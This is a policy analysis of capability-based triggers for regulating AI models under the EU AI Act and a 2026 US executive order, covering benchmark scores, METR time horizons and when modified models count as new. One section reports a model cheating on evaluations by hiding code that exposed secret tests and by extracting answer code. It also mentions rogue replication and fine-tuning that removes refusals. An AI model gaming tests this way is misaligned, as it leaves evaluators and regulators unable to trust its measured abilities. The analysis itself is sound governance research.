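The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets. Web searches in autumn 2026 found neither that list nor any Commission announcement of a designation under Annex XIII. The Commission may have designated a model without prominent notice, but without a confirmed case we can't learn how it weighs the criteria in practice.

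### Who would bear the duties

A designation applies to a model, but a provider has to carry out the duties. The team that fine-tuned the model may not count as a provider, because its fine-tuning used far less than one-third of the original model's training compute, which is the Commission's threshold for treating a modifier as a provider.

According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the one-third figure is only an indicative criterion for whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A small amount of fine-tuning that produced dangerous autonomy would arguably be such a change, even below that figure. In its general FAQ, the Commission also promises case-by-case assessment. Still, a team that had relied on the one-third figure would have good reason to feel misled.

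If the team isn't a provider, the Commission could try to designate the base model. Its developer would then have duties because of a capability someone else added, and the base model itself might not meet the criteria.

Another difficulty is that Article 51 classifies models, not the agent programs, or scaffolds, that run them. The Commission can consider the scaffold, because the designation criteria include the tools a model can use. But the same weights could be harmless in one scaffold and dangerous in another, and a designation would apply to them in both.

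The duties fall on those who place a model on the EU market, which includes offering it for download or through an online service. It also includes internal use that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. A team that ran its agent privately for its own experiments might never place anything on the market, yet an agent that does AI research could be most valuable to its owners when used privately.

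If the Commission overcame these obstacles and designated the model, the team would take on all the duties for systemic-risk models. It would also lose the open-source exemptions from writing technical documentation, informing companies that build on the model and, if the team is outside the EU, appointing a representative there. The duty to protect the model against theft would make little sense for weights that anyone can already download.

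### The American order

The US executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs the heads of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments to create a classified process for benchmarking AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that reaches a certain threshold in these tests becomes a "covered frontier model", regardless of how much compute was used to train it. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects government networks, decides whether a model qualifies.

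The order is not quite clear about which determination it means. Read literally, it lets the director choose the threshold. Under a separate clause, developers can ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model meets that threshold, but the clause doesn't name an official. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, assumes that the director makes the final decision, which seems the natural reading.

Developers can take part by asking whether a model under development would count as covered, by giving the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and by helping the government choose those partners. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models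 where appropriate, so a designation marks a model as useful for defence as well as dangerous.

Participation is voluntary for developers, and the order sets no penalty for declining. The order also expressly rules out using its frontier-model section to create a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that the order provides no new money. But it also reports that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so companies may not feel entirely free to refuse. Ropes & Gray expects that if enough companies join, the voluntary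 process could become a standard that others have to follow in practice.

The order allowed 60 days for the work. On 4 August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a White House official as saying that the framework was finished on time and that talks about the next steps had begun. The benchmarks are classified, so developers may not know beforehand whether their models will count, an objection discussed in a later section.

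In one respect, the American design suits the five-person team's derivative better than the European one does. The order sets no minimum amount of compute and doesn't require a model to match the current flagships. If the NSA director chose a fixed level of hacking skill as the threshold, a cheap derivative that reached it two years after the flagships would still count.

But the order tests for hacking, which is the wrong skill for a second trigger aimed at autonomy and AI research. A hacking test would probably measure some general autonomy, because breaking into a network can take many steps and require recovering from mistakes. But it would be a poor guide to whether a model can design experiments or improve another model's training. The team fine-tuned its model on machine-learning engineering, which doesn't guarantee that the model would be unusually good at finding security holes.

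The procedure also depends on a developer coming forward before release. A small team that had already published its weights would have little reason to come forward, and the 30 days of early access would be useless by then. Open-weight models are exempt from the American tests, as a later section discusses.

| Part of the trigger | EU: designation under Article 51(1)(b) | US: executive order of 2 June 2026 |
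|---|---|---|
| Capability | General capability or impact on the market; autonomy and tool use can be decisive | Advanced cyber capability only |
| Test | No fixed test; the Commission weighs the criteria in Annex XIII and may run its own evaluation | Classified benchmarks |
| Cut-off | Equivalence to the most advanced models, with no set score | A threshold in the classified process |
| Decision-maker | The Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel | The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials |
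| Legal effect | Binding duties to evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents and secure the model, with fines for breaches | Voluntary early access for the government and trusted partners; no licence required |

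## Which capabilities to measure and where to draw the line

Premise 2 is that testers can measure the dangerous skills and that lawmakers can set a threshold on the resulting scale. The American order leaves both tasks to a classified process, and the AI Act specifies no test or threshold score, so neither gives much guidance for writing a published rule. A regulator writing one could score each model's general ability and set a minimum score for regulation, or it could test directly for autonomy and skill at AI research.

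### A general score built from benchmarks

In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) worked out a general score in detail to identify models with high-impact capabilities as the AI Act defines them. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

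In the worked example, 33 models were run on four tests: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, with ten options each), GPQA-diamond (graduate-level science), the hardest level of MATH, and HumanEval (short programming problems). The full proposal adds shortened versions of two tests for agents, one on fixing real software and one on machine-learning engineering.

Models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others, so a single number can capture much of the information in all four. Principal component analysis is a standard way to find that number. It treats each model as a point in a space with one axis per test and finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, called the first principal component. Here that direction runs roughly from models that do badly on all four tests to models that do well on all of them, and a model's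 score is its position along it.

To calculate the score, Hobbhahn and colleagues take the model's result on each test, subtract the average result, divide by the spread, multiply by that test's share in the component, and add up the four numbers. With the constants gathered together, the formula is:

S = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

Here S is the score, M is the result on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, L on the hardest level of MATH and H on HumanEval. The formula uses fractions, so 73.5% is entered as 0.735. A model with average results on all four tests scores about zero. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier only because results on it vary least. After adjusting for spread, each test counts for between 23% and 26% of the total. A plain average would give nearly the same ranking, and the study offers one as a simpler alternative.

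The cut-off is the score of a reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as an example, which sets the cut-off at 0.99. They say o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025, and they leave the choice to the regulator.

The ranking is fairly stable. Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. Dropping any one test gave a tau of 0.91 to 0.93, and recalculating the weights from only three of the 33 models still gave 0.81 on average. A stable ranking is less reassuring for a model close to the line. Mistral Large scored 0.94, and another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have taken it over.

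### How the screen loses a specialised derivative

Running every test on every model would waste a lot of effort, so Hobbhahn and colleagues propose testing in tiers. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. The rest are tested on GPQA-diamond, where the minimum is 40%, and MATH, where it is 45%. Only models that meet these minimums take the remaining tests and get an overall score. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the percentages as illustrative.

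Suppose the five-person team's base model scores 50% on MMLU-Pro, 35% on GPQA-diamond, 35% on MATH and 80% on HumanEval. Its overall score is 1.30 + 1.14 + 0.81 + 1.58 − 5.25, or about −0.42, a little below Llama 3 70B. The team then fine-tunes it on science and mathematics, raising its scores to 60% on GPQA-diamond and 85% on MATH. The overall score rises to about 1.55, between Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and well over the line. These benchmark scores are invented, but in the study's table OpenAI's o3-mini leads GPT-4o by similar margins, 22 points on GPQA-diamond and 48 on MATH.

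The regulator would never see that score. MMLU-Pro is still at 50%, so the derivative drops out at the first step.

The screen works well on the study's sample, where all nine models at or above the line meet every minimum. Most of those models had improved broadly, whereas narrow fine-tuning improves only some skills. The first component accounts for 69% of the variation among the 33 models, and a derivative with one or two unusually strong skills can differ from the rest mostly in the other 31%.

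A looser screen would exclude a model only if it fell short on all three early tests. The derivative would then go on to full testing, but by the study's table, so would eleven of the 24 models below the line. Only two of the 24 would go on if falling short on any one test excluded a model. The full score can also miss improvement in a narrow skill. If the team had instead raised the base model's HumanEval result from 80% to 100%, the overall score would have reached only −0.02, even though programming is the listed skill closest to AI research.

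The table contains some mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 scores −2.66, third from the bottom, because it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. DeepSeek-V3, the model it was trained from, scores 1.83. Further training had produced a stronger model, but a faulty test setup made it look much weaker. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73% on the hardest MATH problems, slightly ahead of o1-preview, which can't be right. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the table a proof of concept and say a real version would have to be far more rigorous.

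The agent tests in the full proposal would use a plain scaffold with a command line, a Python tool and a file editor. That is enough to compare models with each other, but the team's own agent program, with its retries and extra copies, would not affect the score.

Joaquin Vanschoren, one of the three, addresses this weakness of general scores in a companion study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025). He points out that high capability doesn't necessarily mean high risk, and that a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous in a particular field. He proposes a dual trigger, which adds tests for specific risks to the general score. The risks come from the EU's code of practice: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. AI research isn't listed separately, though it bears on loss of control.

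To limit costs, Vanschoren would give the more demanding tests only to models that pass a general capability threshold or are meant for high-risk fields. The team's derivative could easily meet neither condition. A backstop can catch it only if the result of a test for the dangerous skill counts regardless of the model's general score.

### Autonomy as a time horizon

The best-known measure of autonomy is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of tasks, measured by how long they take a human expert, that an agent is expected to complete at a given success rate.

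METR has over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, with success becoming less likely as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50% or 80%.

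If t is the human time for a task and h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on the curve is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where β controls how steeply success falls. An agent with h = 2 hours and β = 1 should complete 80% of 30-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and a fifth of eight-hour tasks. A law that covered models with "a time horizon of one hour" would therefore have to specify the success rate, since this agent's horizon is longer than an hour at 50% success but shorter at 80%.

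A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can work alone. When agents finish a task, they usually do so several times faster than people. The measure is still relevant to autonomy because long tasks tend to require planning and recovery from mistakes.

Unlike most real work, the tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents are compared with people new to the project, not with employees who know it well. METR found that agents do substantially worse when scored on the whole result, not just on what a program can check.

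METR has used time horizons to help judge two of the dangers that a backstop would address: the automation of AI research, and rogue replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps running outside human control. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk step beyond GPT-5. That judgement also relied on the model fitting the existing trend, and on OpenAI not having changed the model's design or training in a worrying way.

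### Three values for one model

The method ran into a problem in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had run in its standard scaffold. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using an approach that the task forbids. On one task, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that exposed the secret tests. On another, the model extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

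The result depends almost entirely on how one treats those attempts. The last column of the table compares each value with an invented legal cut-off of 40 hours, about one working week.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Against a 40-hour line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
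| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above, but the interval includes the line |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given | Above |

METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the test is meant to measure whether the model can do the assigned work. But breaking into the test also takes skill, and that skill may be more relevant to rogue replication. The wording of the instructions can also change how often a model cheats. A law that used time horizons would have to specify in advance how to score cheating and how to word the instructions. Otherwise, the tester's choices would determine which models the law covered.

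Smaller measurement choices also change the results. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports new estimates for 14 models after METR enlarged its set of tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models hadn't changed. Most of the new values were within the old margins of error, which were wide. About five weeks later, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that modelling choices matter more as models complete nearly all the tasks, because few hard tasks remain to constrain the curve.

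METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. This mostly affects flagship models. A derivative of a smaller open-weight model may well have a horizon of a few hours, which the tasks can measure reasonably well.

### Tests of AI research

Several benchmarks test research engineering, the practical side of AI research. METR's time-horizon tasks include some from RE-Bench, a set of such problems in machine learning. METR (2026) ran five tests on Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release. One was a low-budget version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run such a test, so it is suitable for testing derivatives.

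These tests mostly cover work that a program can score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's November 2026 update added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

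A test of engineering alone could therefore exaggerate how close a model is to doing research by itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* provides some evidence of this. It estimates that by October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%. Success also varied widely with the kind of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

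Agents at OpenAI failed more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks in October, while even the lowest of METR's three time-horizon values for GPT-5.6 Sol, in June, was over 11 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues from data like these that benchmark time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's figures come from everyday work, not a controlled test. Still, a lawmaker choosing a cut-off could easily mistake "eight hours" on a benchmark for eight hours of a researcher's job.

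### Thresholds that need a laboratory

Some of the large AI companies' own thresholds for AI research are based on the speed of research instead of test scores. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, has two levels. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical level if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it lets the company make a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. METR was still using version 2 in June 2026, when it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of Critical.

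Anthropic's 2025 policy set a threshold at "dramatic acceleration", meaning roughly two years of past AI progress in one year. Google DeepMind's framework of the same year had one threshold for a model that had made AI progress substantially faster, and another for a model that could do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at a similar cost. The companies revise these documents often, so the exact wording matters less than the kind of evidence each threshold requires.

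A regulator could at least try to test whether a downloaded model works as well as a mid-career engineer, but it could not test for a doubling of a company's rate of progress in the same way, as a recent attempt to measure one shows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work with the company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had access to data on training and computing power and to results from unreleased models, and it interviewed staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but with a lot of uncertainty.

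METR reports that even with that access, much of the evidence fitted more than one explanation, and that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. According to Infobae, Anthropic's staff guessed in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with too few people and overly coarse questions. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has probably already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

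Nobody could collect such evidence about the five-person team's derivative. How much a model speeds up a laboratory's work depends on the laboratory's staff, its chips and its earlier rate of progress, and the team has no earlier rate to double. The same weights might speed up work greatly at a company with a huge data centre and hardly at all on a rented server, so nobody can tell from the downloaded file alone whether the model meets the threshold.

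A regulator would need a proxy, such as a pass mark on research-engineering tasks, and would have to show that the proxy is related to the danger. METR was careful about this step when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5. It tested the model's research skills and considered whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's work, but said it wasn't checking compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

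### Cut-offs that age

A fixed score can quickly become useless. For example, in 2023 the Center for AI Policy, then a new advocacy group in Washington, wanted the US government to license frontier AI. It proposed several criteria, any one of which would bring a model under the rules. One was a score of 70% on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro.

On the forum LessWrong, a commenter asked why the line was at 70%. The group replied that Llama 2, the best open model at the time, scored 68.9%. The group saw little point in regulating weaker models when anyone could use Llama 2 instead, but thought a stronger model might be a starting point for something dangerous. Another commenter, Bleys, answered that dozens of fine-tuned Llama 2 models already scored above 70% and were "laughably far from threats".

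The line was only 1.1 points above a model that anyone could download and improve, so derivatives crossed it almost at once, and they were the wrong ones to regulate. The Center for AI Policy set the line low because it wanted legal authority over any model that might turn out to be dangerous, with a fast exemption for those that clearly weren't, and it expected to raise the number before any law passed. But a score on a general-knowledge exam was a poor way to separate possibly dangerous models from clearly safe ones, wherever the line was set.

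Bleys suggests setting the cut-off at a percentage of the best current performance and having an agency reset it every year. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a similar update every six months. The regulator would retire tests on which the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum, add new tests, and move the cut-off to keep it between the most advanced models and the rest. Models that fell below the new cut-off could lose their status.

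This keeps the number of regulated models manageable, but as a backstop it has the same drawback as the AI Act's moving standard. The invented derivative scores 1.55, above the GPT-4o line of 0.99. If the regulator switched its reference model to o1-preview, the line would rise to 2.79, far above the derivative's score.

Setting the threshold at a fixed level of a dangerous skill avoids this problem. Bleys also made a similar suggestion, which was to let the agency list well-defined capabilities that would trigger regulation automatically. A fixed level would cover more models each year, but at least they would all have the skill the law is about.

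Tasks can still stop being useful, because models may see them in training or become too good at them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee abandons a forecast that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026, and doubts that colleagues can build software tasks long enough to measure the best agents by then. A time horizon has an advantage over a percentage here. It is measured in hours of expert work, so a regulator can replace the tasks and keep the same cut-off. But the 55% jump in GPT-5's horizon suggests that an hour on the new tasks may not equal an hour on the old ones.

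### How much room there is for a line

A regulator that wanted to set the line in hours would have little room to place it. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, which its usual method put at about 11 hours, would not enable fully automated AI research. If that judgement is right, and full automation is the danger, the line belongs somewhere above 11 hours. But the tasks METR used stop giving reliable results at 16 hours, and the range between the two is narrower than the margin of error on the measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's November update includes much longer tasks, which may give regulators more room if testers can agree on how to score them.

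The alternative is to set the line lower, perhaps at eight hours, where testers can measure well, and accept that it marks a warning level rather than the danger itself. An eight-hour line would cover some models that can't do serious harm, so the full set of European duties would be hard to justify there. A duty to notify the regulator and allow further tests would be easier to defend, for the same reason that Heim and Koessler give for light duties above a compute threshold. On the present evidence, premise 2 holds for a warning line of this kind, but not yet for a line meant to mark where a model becomes able to automate AI research.

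## When a modified model or a scaffolded system counts as something new to test

An eight-hour warning line is of little use until a regulator knows what to test and when to test it again. Premise 3 is that someone can identify the changed model or system as a thing to test. Suppose the regulator tests the five-person team's derivative and finds it below the line. A week later the team trains the model on a few thousand more examples, and the week after that it rewrites the agent program without changing the weights. If every update counts as new, the regulator has to test again each time, but if none does, it keeps relying on a test of a product the team has since replaced.

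In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it is modified. The paper is in the same Joint Research Centre series as the general score of Hobbhahn and colleagues. Pacchiardi and colleagues think there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one, and they compare the problem to the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship once every part has been replaced. They suggest using the measurement as one consideration among others, and they leave the cut-off to policymakers.

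### Distance between two profiles

Their first measure compares what the two models can do. Testers give each model a level in each of four broad skills, taken from a companion study: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. The level depends on how hard the questions can get before the model starts to fail them. The four levels form a capability profile.

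If o₁ to o₄ are the original model's levels and a₁ to a₄ are the altered model's, the L1 distance is the sum of the changes, whatever their direction:

L1 = |a₁ − o₁| + |a₂ − o₂| + |a₃ − o₃| + |a₄ − o₄|

The L-infinity distance is the largest single change:

L∞ = max( |a₁ − o₁|, |a₂ − o₂|, |a₃ − o₃|, |a₄ − o₄| )

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer L1 because it takes every skill into account and adds up over successive updates, as long as later updates don't reverse earlier ones. If one update raises reasoning by a level and the next raises search by a level, each update moves the model a distance of 1, and the final model is at a distance of 2 from the original. Under L∞, that total distance would be only 1.

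The table applies both distances to some invented cases. The original model has level 3 in every skill, and reasoning is listed last.

| Change | New profile | L1 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning rises by 2 levels | 3, 3, 3, 5 | 2 | 2 |
| All four skills rise by half a level | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Reasoning falls by 2 levels | 3, 3, 3, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Same weights in a better scaffold | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 |

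With an L1 cut-off of 1.5, the model with much better reasoning counts as new, but so do the one that has improved slightly everywhere, as a model might after a routine update, and the one that has become worse. An L∞ cut-off of 1 would exclude the slightly improved model, but it would still treat a gain of two levels the same as a loss of two levels.

That makes sense for the purpose Pacchiardi and colleagues have in mind. The AI Act requires providers to document their models, and the original documentation would mislead anyone who built a product on the weakened version. But a regulator looking for dangerous skills would waste a test on it. The simplest fix is to count only increases in capability, which would reduce the weakened model's distance to zero.

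Counting capability increases misses modifications that make a model more dangerous but not more capable. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, cite research in which cheap fine-tuning removed a model's trained refusals and left most of its capabilities intact. Such fine-tuning would hardly change the model's capability profile. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding propensities (what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do) to the profile, but leave that to future work.

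The breadth of the four skills is a bigger problem for a backstop. None of them is autonomy or AI research. A large improvement in machine-learning engineering might raise the reasoning score by only half a level, or might not raise it at all. Pacchiardi and colleagues say the profile suits a regulator who wants to ignore a model that has improved at only a few specific tasks. That preference is reasonable for a law about general-purpose models, but the evidence for premise 1 is strongest for those narrow improvements.

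If a regulator instead built the profile from measures of dangerous skills, such as a time horizon and a research engineering score, it could compare the altered model's results directly with the legal threshold. It would then no longer matter how much the model had changed.

### Agreement on individual answers

The second measure, chance adjusted probability agreement (CAPA), compares the two models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. It comes from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025), which studies what happens when one model grades or trains another. The paper found that a model used as a judge favours models whose answers resemble its own.

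Two good models will agree often simply because both are often right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the observed agreement. For each question, one multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option, adds up the products, and then averages over all the questions. E is the agreement expected from two unrelated models that are as accurate as these two. If p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option, and every question has k options, then:

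E = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option.

Suppose the team's derivative and its base model each answer 100 questions with four options, always choosing one option with full confidence. The base model gets 60 right and the derivative 70. Both give the right answer on 55 questions and the same wrong answer on 18, so A is 0.73. E is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 / 3, or 0.46. κ is therefore 0.27 / 0.54, or 0.5, halfway between unrelated models (0) and complete agreement (1). Under the law, the derivative would count as new if κ fell below a set value.

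Setting that value is hard because an unsure model doesn't fully agree even with itself. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 on every question and splits the rest evenly. When it is compared with an exact copy, A and E are both about 0.41, so κ is zero. A regulator would therefore need to know how the original scores against itself before interpreting its score against a derivative. A version of CAPA that uses only the chosen answers avoids this problem, but Goel and colleagues found it less informative.

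The two measures can also produce different results. A derivative might give the same answers as its base model up to a certain difficulty and then do far better on the next level, so its profile would change substantially while most of its answers stayed the same. Conversely, two models with identical profiles can succeed on different questions.

CAPA is better at picking up narrow changes because a regulator can choose questions from the field it is worried about. It also has the weakened-model problem, since swapping the two models doesn't change κ, and so κ can't show which one is better. CAPA also needs multiple-choice questions, but the tests for autonomy and AI research are mostly long tasks without answer options. Goel and colleagues suggest, but did not test, an extension for open answers that assumes two models never make the same mistake.

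### Cheaper signs of change

Either measure requires testing the altered model, which is awkward if the aim is to find out whether the altered model needs testing. Pacchiardi and colleagues call the work "moderately burdensome", and a site with tens of thousands of Llama derivatives would multiply it accordingly. They therefore list some proxies that a modifier could report without running any tests:

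- the money spent on the change
- the compute used
- the amount and variety of the training data
- the strength of the change, such as how many weights it altered and by how much

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use the one-third compute threshold described earlier to determine when a modified model counts as new. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the threshold applies only to outside modifiers, so a developer's own further training never produces a new model.

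No single proxy covers every kind of modification. Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. It uses no training data and hardly any compute, and Pacchiardi and colleagues would measure it only by its strength. A compute threshold would also miss the mathematics verifier that Davidson and colleagues described, but a data threshold would catch it because its training used so many human judgements.

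Pacchiardi and colleagues don't propose cut-offs for the proxies, because nobody has established how well they predict a change in behaviour. The same amount of compute can change a model much more with one method than with another. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for example, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen, which takes far less compute than retraining the whole model. Removing a skill is also much easier than adding one, so a small amount of compute that could erase a model's knowledge of chemistry might not noticeably improve it.

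They want regulators to run experiments first, one modification method at a time. The regulator would choose proxies that describe the method, vary them systematically on several models, and measure how much each model's profile changes. If the proxies predict the change well enough, the regulator can convert a cut-off for behaviour into a cut-off for a proxy, such as the number of training examples. They give the example of storing GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B at 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and recording what each loses.

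Nobody could do this for every method, but they believe that a few popular ones produce most derivatives. That is probably true of ordinary users, but someone who wanted to avoid a test would have a reason to pick a method the regulator hadn't studied. The models in the illustration are also small and old, and a relationship measured on them may not hold for a model close to a dangerous level, which is where the regulator would need it. Even a good prediction would describe the typical fine-tune, so it could miss the unusual ones that a backstop has to catch.

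Under any of these measures, a series of small updates can add up to a large change without triggering a new test. Suppose the cut-off is an L1 distance of 1.5, and the team releases five updates that each raise reasoning by half a level. If the regulator compares each version with the one before, the distance is always 0.5 and no version counts as new, even though the last is 2.5 levels above the original. The regulator has to compare each version with the last one tested. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, raises the same problem for high-risk systems, the Act's category for uses such as hiring and medical devices. It suggests periodically reviewing whether many minor updates have added up to a major one, but warns that this would add to compliance costs.

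### Why a better scaffold is not a new model

The distance in the last row of the table must be zero, because the weights are the same and the testers use the same setup for both. Pacchiardi and colleagues class scaffolding, tool use, better prompts and choosing the best of several answers as system-level techniques that "do not directly modify the underlying model", although they may improve its performance. The researchers leave open how far a regulator should take system-level components into account, but their own measures apply to the model.

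Land's puzzle solver and the adapter for GPT-6 Astra would therefore count as no change. A regulator could rerun the tests with each scaffold attached and get a distance well above zero, but that would be the distance between two systems. A rule that required a new test only for a new model would never require that comparison.

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) draw much the same boundary after reviewing several hundred papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents. They define a model as its trained parameters and the architecture that determines how to use them, and a system as one or more models plus an interface and whatever else connects them to the outside world. By this definition, an agent with memory and tools is a system. They criticize Pacchiardi and colleagues for asking how much a model has changed without first defining the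 model.

Under Sun and colleagues' definition, a LoRA adapter is part of the model because it consists of trained parameters and does nothing by itself, while a written instruction at the start of every conversation is not. Prompt tuning is less clear. A developer uses training to find a string of numbers that works like a written instruction, and leaves the original weights unchanged. Pacchiardi and colleagues list this under fine-tuning, and Sun and colleagues' definition would presumably count the learned numbers as part of the model. Two modifiers could therefore get a similar improvement, one by training a prompt and the other by writing it, and only the first would have changed the model.

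The same distinction applies to tools. Fine-tuning a model to use a search engine, as with Toolformer, changes the model, while connecting an already capable model to the same search engine does not. The five-person team did some of each, and the distinction is of little help in identifying which part of its work made the agent more dangerous.

Elsewhere in European law, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system must put it through a new assessment, and CERRE thinks that new tools, agent scaffolding or a revised system prompt could count as such a modification. But this rule compares the changed system with one already assessed for a stated purpose. As CERRE points out, a general-purpose agent has no such assessment and no single purpose, so there is nothing to compare it with. The rules for high-risk systems also don't take effect until late 2027 or 2028.

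### Designating the weights

The object to which a capability trigger attaches duties affects how often regulators have to decide whether something is new. The weights are the most definite option because they are a file, and two regulators with the same file and test setup should get similar results. When someone copies an open-weight model, the designation can apply to the copy too. The European rules already classify models, so a trigger on weights would need the least new law.

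The drawback is that the danger may come from models used together. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) imagine a company with a highly capable agent that has no knowledge of how to make biological weapons and a much weaker model that has that knowledge. Each might pass a test alone, but the two might be dangerous together.

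A designation that covered only the exact weights file would also be trivial to escape, because changing a few numbers produces a different file with the same abilities. Covering similar files too would require a measure of similarity, which would have all the difficulties of L1 and CAPA.

### Designating the system

The system is closer to what people worry about, and it is what tests such as METR's measure. Designating the system would also put the duties on the people who assemble it. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the developers of the system, not those of the underlying model, because it found that the parts added around the model had drawn out the content.

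A system is harder to define than a file of model weights. A team might change its agent program several times a day, and after each change the regulator would have to ask again whether the system was new. If the regulator designated the agent, the team could delete the program, keep the weights and write a different program the next week. With an open-weight model, thousands of people can build systems that nobody else ever sees.

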